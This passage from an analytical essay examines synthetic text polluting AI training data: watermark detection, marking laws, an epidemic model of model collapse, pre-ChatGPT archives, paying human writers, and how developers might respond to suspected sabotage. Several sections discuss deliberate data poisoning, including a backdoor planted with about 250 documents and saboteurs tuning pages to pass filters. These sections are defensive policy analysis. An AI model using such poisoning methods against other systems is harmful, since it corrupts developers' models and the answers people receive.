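- A marked text of 200 words has about 120 favoured words. An unmarked text reaches that count about 0.3% of the time, so the p-value is 0.3%.
- A marked text of 1,000 words has about 600, and the p-value is below one in a billion.
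- A marked product description of 20 words has about 12, and the p-value is 25%, which is hardly evidence at all.

Length helps less if the text is predictable, as computer code often is. If the model had a choice at only 40 words of a 200-word program, the expected count would be 104 instead of 120, and the p-value would be about 30%. Susser and colleagues note that strengthening the mark can distort the text. They also describe newer designs whose output nobody can tell from unmarked text without the key, but these also need some unpredictability in the text.

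### Measuring the total

Because of this weakness, Susser and colleagues would use watermarks mainly to estimate how much synthetic text there is overall. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease, which shows how far an infection has spread without testing any individual.

Take 10,000 of the 20-word product descriptions, 3,000 of them marked. Nobody can say which ones are marked. But about 53% of the 200,000 words will be favoured, and the marked share follows from the same kind of calculation as the detector correction in section 2:

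(0.53 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.30.

Chance would usually move this estimate by no more than two or three percentage points. Users' edits are a bigger problem. If they lower the favoured share in marked texts from 60% to 55% and nobody corrects for this, the estimate falls to 15%.

Susser and colleagues also prefer totals because a professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing synthetic text may wrongly accuse a student. A university that knows only the overall share of synthetic text can still change how it sets assignments, and students have little reason to scrub the mark from their text when it can't get them into trouble.

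Totals could also help with the tax. If each developer used its own watermark key, officials could sample a public crawl and estimate how much of each developer's text had reached it. They could then tax developers for published text without having to deal with publishers. But a developer taxed this way would have a good reason to weaken its watermark.

Even if a developer knows the total, it still has to judge pages one by one to clean a corpus. It can tolerate more mistakes than a professor can, because wrongly deleting a page doesn't ruin anyone's career. If it accepted losing roughly 5% of the human-written pages, it would catch nearly nine in ten of the marked 200-word texts above, but only a quarter of the 20-word ones.

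### Why one developer gains little by marking alone

Suppose each of the five developers releases 9 units of text, and one of them marks its output. If it publishes the detector, everyone can remove its text, which reduces the damage to itself and to each rival by 9. If it keeps the detector private, it gets the same reduction and its rivals get none. A company that competes with those rivals for customers will probably keep the detector private. In both cases, the developer still suffers 36 in damage from the other four's unmarked text.

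An AI company that marks its text can also lose customers, because people who want to pass off a chatbot's work as their own may switch to a competitor. Susser and colleagues expect AI companies to have little interest in producing evidence of where consumers put AI-generated text. They think business customers are more likely to welcome marks, because a company that pays for AI wants to know how much its staff use it.

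Sharing the detector is risky because, with most current designs, anyone who has it also has the key and can forge the mark. Google DeepMind published the method behind its SynthID text watermark in 2024, but a rival would still need the key to find the mark in billions of documents. Google also offers a public tool for checking content, which suits someone with a single suspicious article better than a developer with a whole corpus.

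The corrective charge could give developers a reason to mark their output, which they now lack. If a mark lowered the damage to each rival from 1 to 0.1, the right charge would fall from 4 to 0.4, so a developer would save 3.6 in charges on every unit it marked. Governments have instead chosen to require marks.

### What the marking laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output, whether text, images, audio or video, in a machine-readable form that lets others detect it as artificial. The duty applies as far as is technically feasible and exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Susser and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date and note that the Act doesn't fix a technical method. Anyone relying on the duty would need to check whether a transitional period covers the system. Article 50 also requires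 those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The roofer's page probably wouldn't count as a matter of public interest.

China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated text and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Visible labels may be more useful than hidden ones for filtering training data, because metadata tends to be lost when a developer extracts the text from a page or a user copies it. A filter can search for the words of a visible label, as long as the publisher has left them in.

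California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text, so it doesn't protect text corpora. The state legislature delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026.

All three laws mainly aim to stop people from being deceived, and none seems to have been written with training data in mind. A developer could comply with any of them without giving its rivals a detector that can check text in bulk. The laws also leave gaps that matter more for a training corpus than for a reader, such as not covering a paragraph copied from a labelled page without the label.

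### Contamination as an epidemic

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tries to work out how much marking and filtering is enough by treating contamination as an infectious disease. Contaminated models infect corpora, contaminated corpora infect models, and filtering or retraining cures them. Whether the disease spreads depends on its reproduction number, *R*₀, which is roughly the number of new infections one case causes when nobody is immune. If *R*₀ is below 1, the disease dies out.

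With two populations that infect each other, the formula is

*R*₀ = √[(*b*₁ × *b*₂) / (*c*₁ × *c*₂)].

Here *b*₁ is the monthly rate at which contaminated models infect corpora, and *b*₂ the rate at which contaminated corpora infect models. *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the rates at which corpora and models, respectively, stop being contaminated, through cleaning or replacement. Wang's baseline values are *b*₁ = 0.216, *b*₂ = 0.34, *c*₁ = 0.119 and *c*₂ = 0.09, which give an *R*₀ of 2.62. If a measure protected a share *v* of both corpora and models, both infection rates would fall by that share and *R*₀ would become 2.62 × (1 − *v*). *R*₀ drops below 1 when *v* exceeds about 62%.

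#### How much of this rests on assumptions

Wang presents the 62% as the output of a scenario rather than a target for policy, and nearly all of its inputs are assumptions. The cleaning rate for corpora, for example, is a detector accuracy of about 85% multiplied by a guess that 12% of platforms use detectors. Only *b*₁ draws on a trend in data, and that trend consists of six estimates of how common synthetic text is. The last estimate, 74% in April 2025, is a projection. Wang's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios have reproduction numbers of 1.10 and 6.63, which would put the threshold at 9% and 85%.

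The calibration also makes an epidemic almost inevitable. Wang calculates *b*₁ by adding the monthly growth of synthetic text to *c*₁. Even if synthetic text had stopped growing, *b*₁ would equal *c*₁ and *R*₀ would be 1.94, because the assumed rates for models are high enough on their own.

The analogy has a more basic problem. It assumes that only contaminated language models infect corpora, so a web with clean corpora and clean models would stay clean forever. The web was close to that state in late 2022. ChatGPT had learned mostly from human writing, but people still filled web pages with its output. A chatbot can write synthetic text without being contaminated first, so there may be no threshold below which the pollution dies out.

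#### The ranking of remedies

Wang tested six interventions by changing the rates in the formula.

| Intervention | Assumed effect | Lowest *R*₀ reached |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with watermarks | Corpora and models recover faster | Below 1, at 63% intensity |
| Training more models on clean data | Fewer infections in both directions | Below 1, at 63% coverage |
| Limiting the output of the most-used models | Fewer models infected | 1.015 |
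| Shared detection standards | Corpora and models recover faster | 1.142 |
| Limiting the volume of synthetic text | Fewer corpora infected | 1.172 |
| Provenance records | Corpora recover faster and fewer get infected | 1.340 |

Wang warns that this order reflects the algebra, not measured effects. It also seems to depend on where the tests stopped. A measure that lowers only one of the two infection rates has to cut it by about 85.4%, because the square root makes the necessary cut larger (the paper mistakenly says smaller). The formula gives the 1.172 for limiting volume at a cut of 80%, and the 1.015 for limiting popular models at 85%. Both measures would apparently have succeeded if the tests had included slightly larger cuts, so the table is a poor reason to prefer watermarks to limits on volume.

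#### The experiments with GPT-2

The paper's experiments are more informative than its epidemic formula and don't depend on it. In each generation, Wang trained a fresh copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 2,000 passages, some written by humans and the rest by the previous generation's model. Wang then measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts human text it hasn't seen.

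| Synthetic share of the training passages | Perplexity after seven generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

The model collapsed without human text, but when a quarter of the training text was synthetic, which is close to the estimated share for the web, perplexity rose by only about 3%, mostly in the first generation. The results show no sharp threshold like the one in the formula. They also can't show whether perplexity rose because the synthetic passages did harm or because the human passages they replaced were lost.

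Wang also tested whether text from several models does less damage than text from one. With fully synthetic training data, using five models instead of one lowered the rise in perplexity from 87.6 to 85.6, which may be chance. With 50% synthetic data, it made no difference. These results don't answer section 2's question of whether a developer's own output hurts it more than its rivals' output does, because all five models were copies of GPT-2 with slightly different training and resembled one another far more than Claude resembles Gemini.

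### Human text from before the chatbots

The safest source of human writing is an archive collected before ChatGPT's release. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare such text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it is less radioactive. They point out that anyone can change the date stamp on a file. A copy in an independent archive is harder to fake, because the archive recorded when it collected the page.

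They worry that established companies will keep this advantage to themselves. A firm that ran an email service or a grammar checker before 2022 may have a huge store of human text that no newcomer can obtain. Such firms also have millions of users whose reactions help improve their chatbots.

European competition law offers newcomers little help. To get access to a company's data, a newcomer would have to prove that the company is dominant and is abusing its position by withholding the data. The company could then offer a justification, such as privacy. These cases take years, and a start-up funded by venture capital can seldom wait that long. Germany introduced a rule aimed at such claims in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has yet to prove effective.

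They therefore propose requiring holders of large clean datasets to share them with anyone who can show a need, for a payment based on reasonable costs. A data trustee, perhaps an international organisation, would store surviving text from before 2022 and add new text it could verify as human-written. They think text from 2024 may still be clean enough to use, or that developers may learn to clean it. Commercial users would pay royalties, and non-commercial researchers might pay nothing.

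The case for compulsory sharing is weaker for web pages than for private data. Common Crawl already gives away its old crawls, so a newcomer can train on the public web of 2015 without anybody's permission. The newcomer mainly lacks emails, messages and stored documents, whose authors have the best reason to object. Federated learning could let developers train on these texts without receiving copies, but it would not remove every privacy risk.

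A central archive would also be an attractive target for hacking and deliberate contamination, both of which Burden and colleagues mention. A few hundred poisoned documents could reach every developer that trusted the archive, so the trustee would have to check new material strictly and keep unaltered copies of the old material.

Old text also loses value as the world changes. If an archive from 2021 lost a tenth of its remaining value each year, it would have 59% of its original value in 2026 and 35% in 2031.

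### Paying for new human text

A subsidy for human writing addresses the part of the damage that a tax on synthetic text can't repair. In the five-developer model, it would leave the volume of synthetic text at 9 units, but it might bring back some of the forum answers that people have stopped writing.

Peukert favours a statutory licence that lets developers train on any published work if they pay a royalty set by an independent authority. The royalty is meant to encourage future work rather than reward old work, because the value of AI depends on a continuing supply of good text. Peukert cites evidence that creators produce less once they learn that developers have trained on their work. In the study's simulations, the licence does better than the alternatives under most assumptions. Free use gives no support to new work, and an opt-out with no payment to those who stay in is the worst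 option because it also shrinks the existing supply.

According to the study, users would bear most of the royalties through higher prices, which seems fair if they also get most of the benefit. Fraud is a more awkward problem, because a payment for human text also rewards anyone who can fake it. Suppose a fund receives 10,000 human pages and 10,000 synthetic ones and checks them with Open Pangram, at the English error rates in section 2. It would pay for 9,550 human pages and 2,750 synthetic ones, so 22% of the money would go to chatbot text, and the writers of the other 450 human pages would get nothing for them. Cheats would also learn which pages pass. Paying only known writers or established publications would reduce the fraud, but it would exclude strangers who answer questions on forums.

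#### Why an ordinary market buys too little

Some developers already buy text from writers, but *Market Design for AI* argues that such a market would fail even if negotiation were free.

Suppose the developer gains 1 from each unit of quality, and producing *q* units costs the writer *q*²/2. A writer who gets a price *p* per unit will produce *p* units, because the next one would cost more than it earned. So to get *q* units, the developer must pay *q* for each, which leaves it a gain of *q* − *q*². This gain is largest at *q* = 0.5. Their combined gain is *q* − *q*²/2, which is largest at *q* = 1. The developer buys half the amount that maximizes their combined gain because buying more would raise the price of every unit.

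When many writers produce similar work, the market delivers about 79% of the best amount instead of half. More of the same is worth so little that even the best amount from each writer is small. The paper calls the difference an "originality penalty", meaning that original writers' effort falls further short of the best level, not that they get a lower price than the others.

The penalty gets worse if the developer has to offer everyone the same price. Suppose imitators supply nine units for every original one, and the developer already has so much imitative text that more is worthless. It must then buy ten units to get one worth 1, so it won't pay more than 0.1 for each. Experts who can earn more elsewhere leave, and more imitative text can't replace their knowledge.

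The paper's remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all the writers at once. In the single-writer example, the intermediary would pay the full price of 1, so the writer would produce 1 unit. It would then deduct a fixed fee so that the developer also gained. If the writer and the developer split the gain equally, each would get 0.25. In the ordinary market, the developer also gets 0.25, but the writer gets only 0.125.

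The intermediary would need to know how original each writer is, and the paper assumes that it does. The intermediary would probably also need an exemption from competition law. A statutory licence is simpler to run, but one with a single rate for everything would have the same problem with imitators.

The paper may be too pessimistic about the market itself. Its model has only one buyer, whereas several developers could compete for a good writer, who could sell the same text to all of them. The result with nine imitators also depends on a single price, which the paper assumes to keep the mathematics manageable, but a developer that can recognise original work could pay more for it.

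### Rules for shared collections

Much of the best human text belongs to communities, such as Wikipedia's, that have never sold it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people look after shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that many do it well without a tax or a private owner. They agree on who may use the resource and how, watch one another, and punish those who break the rules. Noroozian and colleagues want to apply this approach to open collections on the web.

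Most sites still rely on robots.txt, which identifies crawlers by name but not by purpose, so a site that tries to keep out AI developers may also shut out researchers and web archives. Noroozian and colleagues want standards that at least distinguish crawlers for AI training from those for search engines and archives, and sanctions for developers that ignore those standards. They would also update the Creative Commons licences that many open collections use. These licences were written to help material spread, and they give the owner no way to state a preference about AI training.

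Along with these rules on what developers take, a community needs control over what people contribute. Synthetic text often looks convincing, so checking it takes time, and small groups such as the editors of a minority-language encyclopedia have little to spare. Some rules work without anyone having to detect synthetic text. Susser and colleagues describe a large preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review, that stopped accepting surveys and position papers in computer science after AI-written submissions overwhelmed it. The server needed evidence only that this category as a whole had become too much work to check, but the rule also shut out people who had written their surveys themselves.

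Ostrom's approach depends on knowing who belongs to the group. An encyclopedia can ban an editor and a forum can delete an answer, but the web has no membership, so nobody can expel the roofer. Commons rules could therefore protect some of the most valuable collections, provided people still want to contribute to them, while the rest of the web keeps filling with synthetic text.

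## Choosing a response when the motive is uncertain

In section 5, the probability of sabotage given the same three clues was 20% or 80%, depending on whether one innocent cause could explain all of them. A developer with a faulty model may never find out which figure is right, but it still has to choose a response. If it treats a side effect as sabotage, it may start a dispute with a company that did nothing unusual, and other companies may become more secretive to avoid the same treatment. A saboteur, however, will learn that it can attack without consequences if the developer treats its sabotage as a side effect.

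### Treating a side effect as sabotage

Suppose the five developers agree to release 5 units each, so each earns 12.5 a month. They can't see one another's output, so every month they measure the synthetic text in the latest crawl. If the amount jumps, they assume somebody has broken the agreement, and they all go back to releasing 9 units each for five months, earning 4.5 each a month.

The figure can also jump by chance when nobody has broken the agreement, for instance because the crawler visited more small-business sites. If this happens in 10% of months, restraint lasts ten months on average, followed by five months of retaliation. The long-run average is (10 × 12.5 + 5 × 4.5) / 15, or about 9.8 a month. If it happens in 50% of months, restraint lasts only two months on average, and the long-run average is about 6.8.

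Cartels face this problem too. Clarke (1983) credits George Stigler with the point that apparent cheating may be only an unusual observation. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel under uncertain demand. Its members see the market price, which falls both when one of them secretly sells more and when customers buy less. They hold back output while the price stays above a threshold, and after it falls below, they compete for several periods. Price wars therefore break out even though nobody cheats. The firms can't forgive a low price, because each could then cheat without consequences.

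The same is true of the developers. One that breaks the agreement earns 20.5 that month, a gain of 8. With 10% false alarms, it loses about 27 over five months of retaliation, because it earns 4.5 a month instead of the average 9.8. Breaking the agreement is therefore a net loss if it raises the chance of an alarm by more than 30 percentage points. With 50% false alarms, the average is only 6.8 even if everyone complies, so a developer loses only about 11 over five months of retaliation. Even a breach that was certain to set off the alarm would raise the chance by only 50 points, for an expected loss of 5.7, which is less than the gain of 8. Every developer would do better to cheat, so the agreement would collapse and the average would fall to 4.5.

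Secrecy could push the developers from the first situation into the second. A developer that has been falsely accused may stop describing its crawls or sharing its detector, which leaves its rivals with fewer ways to explain a jump. Independent audits could help. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied cartels whose members know one another's quantities but not their prices. Some real cartel members have hired an international accounting firm to check their sales reports, and an auditor could similarly count the developers' output.

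It might seem safer to respond to weak evidence as long as the response is mild. A passage from the economist David Pearce, which yyasuda (2010) quotes in *Green Porter model and APS1986*, argues that this is generally less efficient, because the weaker evidence is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Here is an example with invented error rates:

| Alarm | False alarms, per month | Breaches caught | Months of retaliation needed to deter a breach | Average earnings |
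|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20% | 88% | 3 | 9.5 |
| Strict | 0.5% | 28% | 4 | 12.3 |

The strict alarm misses most breaches, but the developers hardly ever punish one another for nothing.

As far as outsiders know, developers have no such agreement, so at present a false accusation can't destroy one. It could still end useful habits such as publishing lists of bad domains. It could also lead developers to try to hurt one another, which would be worse than a return to self-interest. If they did this for the five months, each would release 10 units and earn nothing, and the average with 10% false alarms would be 8.3.

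### Treating sabotage as a side effect

The corrective charge in section 7 is set on the assumption that developers are self-interested. If they care only about relative payoff, a charge of 4 per unit cuts each developer's volume from 10 units to 6, and the best volume is 5. If all five are like this, each earns 12 before paying the charge, compared with 12.5 at the best volume and nothing without a charge. So the charge achieves most of the possible gain even when the officials who set it are wrong about the motive.

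The charge of 5 that returns the money in equal shares works even better. The refund doesn't influence a developer that cares only about relative payoff, because its rivals get the same amount. It therefore responds to the full charge of 5 and stops at 5 units, the same point as a self-interested developer.

The charge doesn't work against a few targeted documents, because the harm they do doesn't depend on how many there are. The backdoor in section 5 took about 250 documents. If one unit of text represented a million pages, a saboteur would owe 0.001 for those documents, however much damage they did. An official could charge for the actual damage instead, but would first have to find the pages, and deleting them would then be simpler than charging for them.

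A penalty for this kind of attack, like the court awards in section 7, has to account for the cases that nobody proves. It should also be high enough to stop the attack altogether, because text written only to break a rival's model has no value worth keeping. A chatbot that pollutes training data incidentally is useful to its customers, so its developer should pay for the damage and keep offering the chatbot if it is still worthwhile after that expense.

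### Responses sorted by the proof they need

| What the responder has to know | Responses | Harm done if it misjudges the motive |
|---|---|---|
| That the text is bad | Filtering, provenance records, dated archives | Very little |
| Where the text came from | Blocking a site or account, asking for a correction, offering to pay for a fix, charging by volume | An honest publisher may lose visitors, or a developer may pay slightly too much or too little |
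| That somebody intended the harm | Accusing a company of sabotage, seeking punitive damages or a prosecution, retaliating | Possibly a long conflict with an innocent company |

Motive does matter somewhat for filtering. A careless publisher won't notice a filter, but a saboteur can test its pages against public filters and add missing full stops so that they pass. A developer that suspects an attack should therefore keep the details of its filter private, which takes little effort and doesn't require accusing anyone.

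Developers also have a legal reason to filter before they know the motive. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google can be directly liable for incorrect answers in its AI summaries (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The case didn't involve poisoning, but if a developer is liable for what its product tells people, showing that somebody else planted the mistake may not help much.

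### The law on deliberate corruption of public text

No court seems to have decided whether it is unlawful to corrupt public text that others choose to scrape. The American decisions covered in The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) are about whether developers may copy text, and a short search found no ruling on poisoned training text. For now, we can only reason about how existing laws might apply.

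#### Computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data, which seems to cover poisoning a corpus. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, a scholarly paper, suggests that poisoning could violate the Act, according to *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon*, an article by the marketing company HubSpot. The article predicts that a developer would compare poisoning with knowingly sharing a computer virus.

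One weakness of the comparison is that a virus runs on the victim's machine uninvited, whereas a developer uses a crawler to request the page and then decides to train on it. The saboteur could argue that the developer authorized the copying. The developer could reply that it agreed to copy an ordinary web page, not one written to break its model. That reply would be more convincing if the site showed the bad text only to that developer's crawler.

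The same Act prohibits access to a computer without authorization, but someone who publishes on their own website isn't accessing anyone else's computer. Site owners have tried to use this rule against scrapers. Duane Morris, a law firm, points out that scraping may not involve the kind of hacking the rule was conventionally aimed at. According to Troutman, another law firm, a federal appeals court strongly indicated in hiQ v. LinkedIn that ordinary scraping doesn't break this law, even if a site's terms forbid it. So a site owner accused of poisoning probably can't argue in defense that the crawler was committing a computer crime.

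Ignoring robots.txt doesn't necessarily put the crawler in the wrong either. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, describes a US decision that the file is more like a "keep off the grass" sign than a technical barrier to copyrighted work. The decision didn't address whether a site owner who uses robots.txt may plant false text in the pages it covers. Scraping can still break a contract or infringe copyright, as Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, so the self-defence argument isn't hopeless.

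Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the reliability of data, and can also cover reckless ones. The main difficulty would again be showing that putting a page on one's own website was an unauthorised act in relation to the developer's computer.

#### Tort

A developer could instead sue for damages in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Its loss would be purely financial, and courts in common-law countries are reluctant to compensate such losses when the defendant was merely careless. They are more willing when someone maliciously publishes falsehoods about the claimant's own product, but wrong answers about a programming language usually wouldn't qualify.

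Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过* describes a case in Hangzhou in which a user sued the company behind a chatbot that had given wrong information about applying to a university. The court held that purely financial loss didn't by itself make the company's conduct unlawful. It asked whether the company had breached a duty of care, and decided that it hadn't.

#### Unfair competition

The closest ruling comes from Wuxi, in eastern China, where two companies sold competing software for managing stock and sales. One used AI to write large numbers of articles about the other's product and published them on its website with links to its own software. According to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026), the court found that the articles took traffic and business from the rival and filled the web with junk that caused "data pollution", and held that this was unfair competition.

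The court awarded 3,000 yuan (roughly $440), 荔枝新闻 reports in *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026). That is unlikely to deter a company that expects to escape liability most of the time, though the judge said the warning mattered more than the amount. China's Supreme People's Court published the judgment in September 2026 as a "typical case". National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Anti-Unfair Competition* explains that such cases guide lower courts without binding them.

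The case doesn't settle the question of training data. The company wanted visitors from search engines, and its articles would have been worth publishing even if no developer had trained on them, so under section 5's test any harm to language models was a side effect. But the ruling suggests that a Chinese court could penalise pollution that harms a competitor without finding that anyone meant to spoil a model.

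In another Chinese case, a social media platform sued two companies over a tool that wrote fake product recommendations in the platform's style. An appeal court in Hangzhou awarded the platform 100,000 yuan. According to People's Daily's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, the court treated the platform's body of authentic posts as an interest that competition law can protect. The companies argued that the tool was neutral, but Global Times' *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* reports that they lost because they had failed to take reasonable care.

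This reasoning could apply to companies whose customers do the publishing, which is how most synthetic text reaches the web, but probably not to an ordinary chatbot. The appeal court considered whether the service used generative AI, was built for a specific setting, steered users towards a particular kind of post, and was run for profit. The French roofer's chatbot meets the first condition and probably the last, but nobody designed it to fill one platform with fake experiences. The court in the university case also imposed a much lighter duty on a general-purpose chatbot.

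陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law researchers in China, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that the proof required depends on the claim. A company that invents rankings or reviews can be liable for false advertising even if no chatbot ever repeats them. A claim that somebody disrupted an AI service by technical means is harder to prove, because a chatbot can repeat a false statement without being disrupted in the legal sense. A developer who could bring both claims would therefore do better to start with false advertising.

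### Who should have to prove what

A developer can leave a page out of its own corpus without proving sabotage, since nobody has a right to be included. The burden of proof for an accusation of sabotage should be on the accuser, because an innocent company can seldom prove that it had no hostile aim, and retaliation harms developers whether or not the suspect is guilty. The five developers would lose a total of 200 over five months of retaliation. If the probability of sabotage is 20%, retaliation is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than 1,000 in damage from a guilty suspect. At 93%, the figure from section 5 for correlated clues plus an incriminating message, it would have to prevent more than about 215.

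The starting odds also matter. China's Ministry of State Security said in April 2026 that companies often use data poisoning in malicious competition, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*. If so, one case in 100 may be too low a starting point. But the ministry's examples of polluted source text are invented product descriptions, fake reviews and hostile comparisons, which are usually meant to win a chatbot's recommendations, not to make the chatbot worse.

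An accuser shouldn't have to prove facts that only the suspect can know. China's top court took this approach to copyright in rules it issued in September 2026. 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and training process, because others can't obtain it. Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* adds that a court may draw an adverse inference when a party withholds key electronic data without good reason. The same approach would suit a sabotage case, where the suspect's filter list might settle the matter.

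A company's refusal to show its training data is stronger evidence of sabotage if innocent companies rarely refuse. Training data is commercially sensitive, so suppose 60% of innocent companies would refuse to show it to a rival, compared with 90% of saboteurs. A refusal would then raise a 20% probability of sabotage only to 27%. If an independent examiner read the records in confidence, perhaps only 20% of innocent companies would refuse. A refusal would then raise the probability to 53%, assuming saboteurs still refused 90% of the time. It would therefore be worth appointing an examiner before treating a refusal as strong evidence.

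An accuser's evidence also needs checking. In a Shanghai trademark case, a company repeatedly searched Baidu until the search engine's AI wrongly linked the company's trademark with another business, then sued over the link. The court fined the company 100,000 yuan for fabricating evidence, according to Mondaq's *全国初、AIの「幻覚」を悪用した商標権侵害訴訟に10万元の司法制裁*. 陈 and 朱 recommend repeated tests at different times, together with records of what was published and when, because a single chatbot answer proves little.

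### A decision procedure

1. **Begin at once, without naming anyone.** Save dated copies of the suspicious pages and a record of every test. Repeat the faulty answer with web search switched off, and compare what the site shows to browsers with what it shows to crawlers. Remove the pages from the next training corpus and test the model again.
2. **Once the source is known, ask for a correction.** Block the site if its owner refuses or doesn't answer. Other developers should get the evidence along with the warning, so that they can judge it for themselves. At this stage the accuser has to show that the text is wrong and where it came from, but not why anyone published it.
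3. **If the text comes from a rival's model, offer to pay for a fix.** Lawyers should check the offer first, and a refusal is a reason to look further.
4. **Seek private records if no single innocent explanation fits the clues.** An independent examiner or a court should see the records before the rival's engineers do.
5. **Allege sabotage only with evidence that ties a person's decision to the harm.** Section 5 gives examples from messages and code. A civil claim may succeed where a prosecution would not. In China, for example, facts that fall short of the criminal standard can still meet the civil one, as Legal 500's *News & Cases From China* (2026) notes.

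Even proof of deliberate harm wouldn't justify poisoning the public web in return, because the bad text would also reach the three developers outside the dispute.
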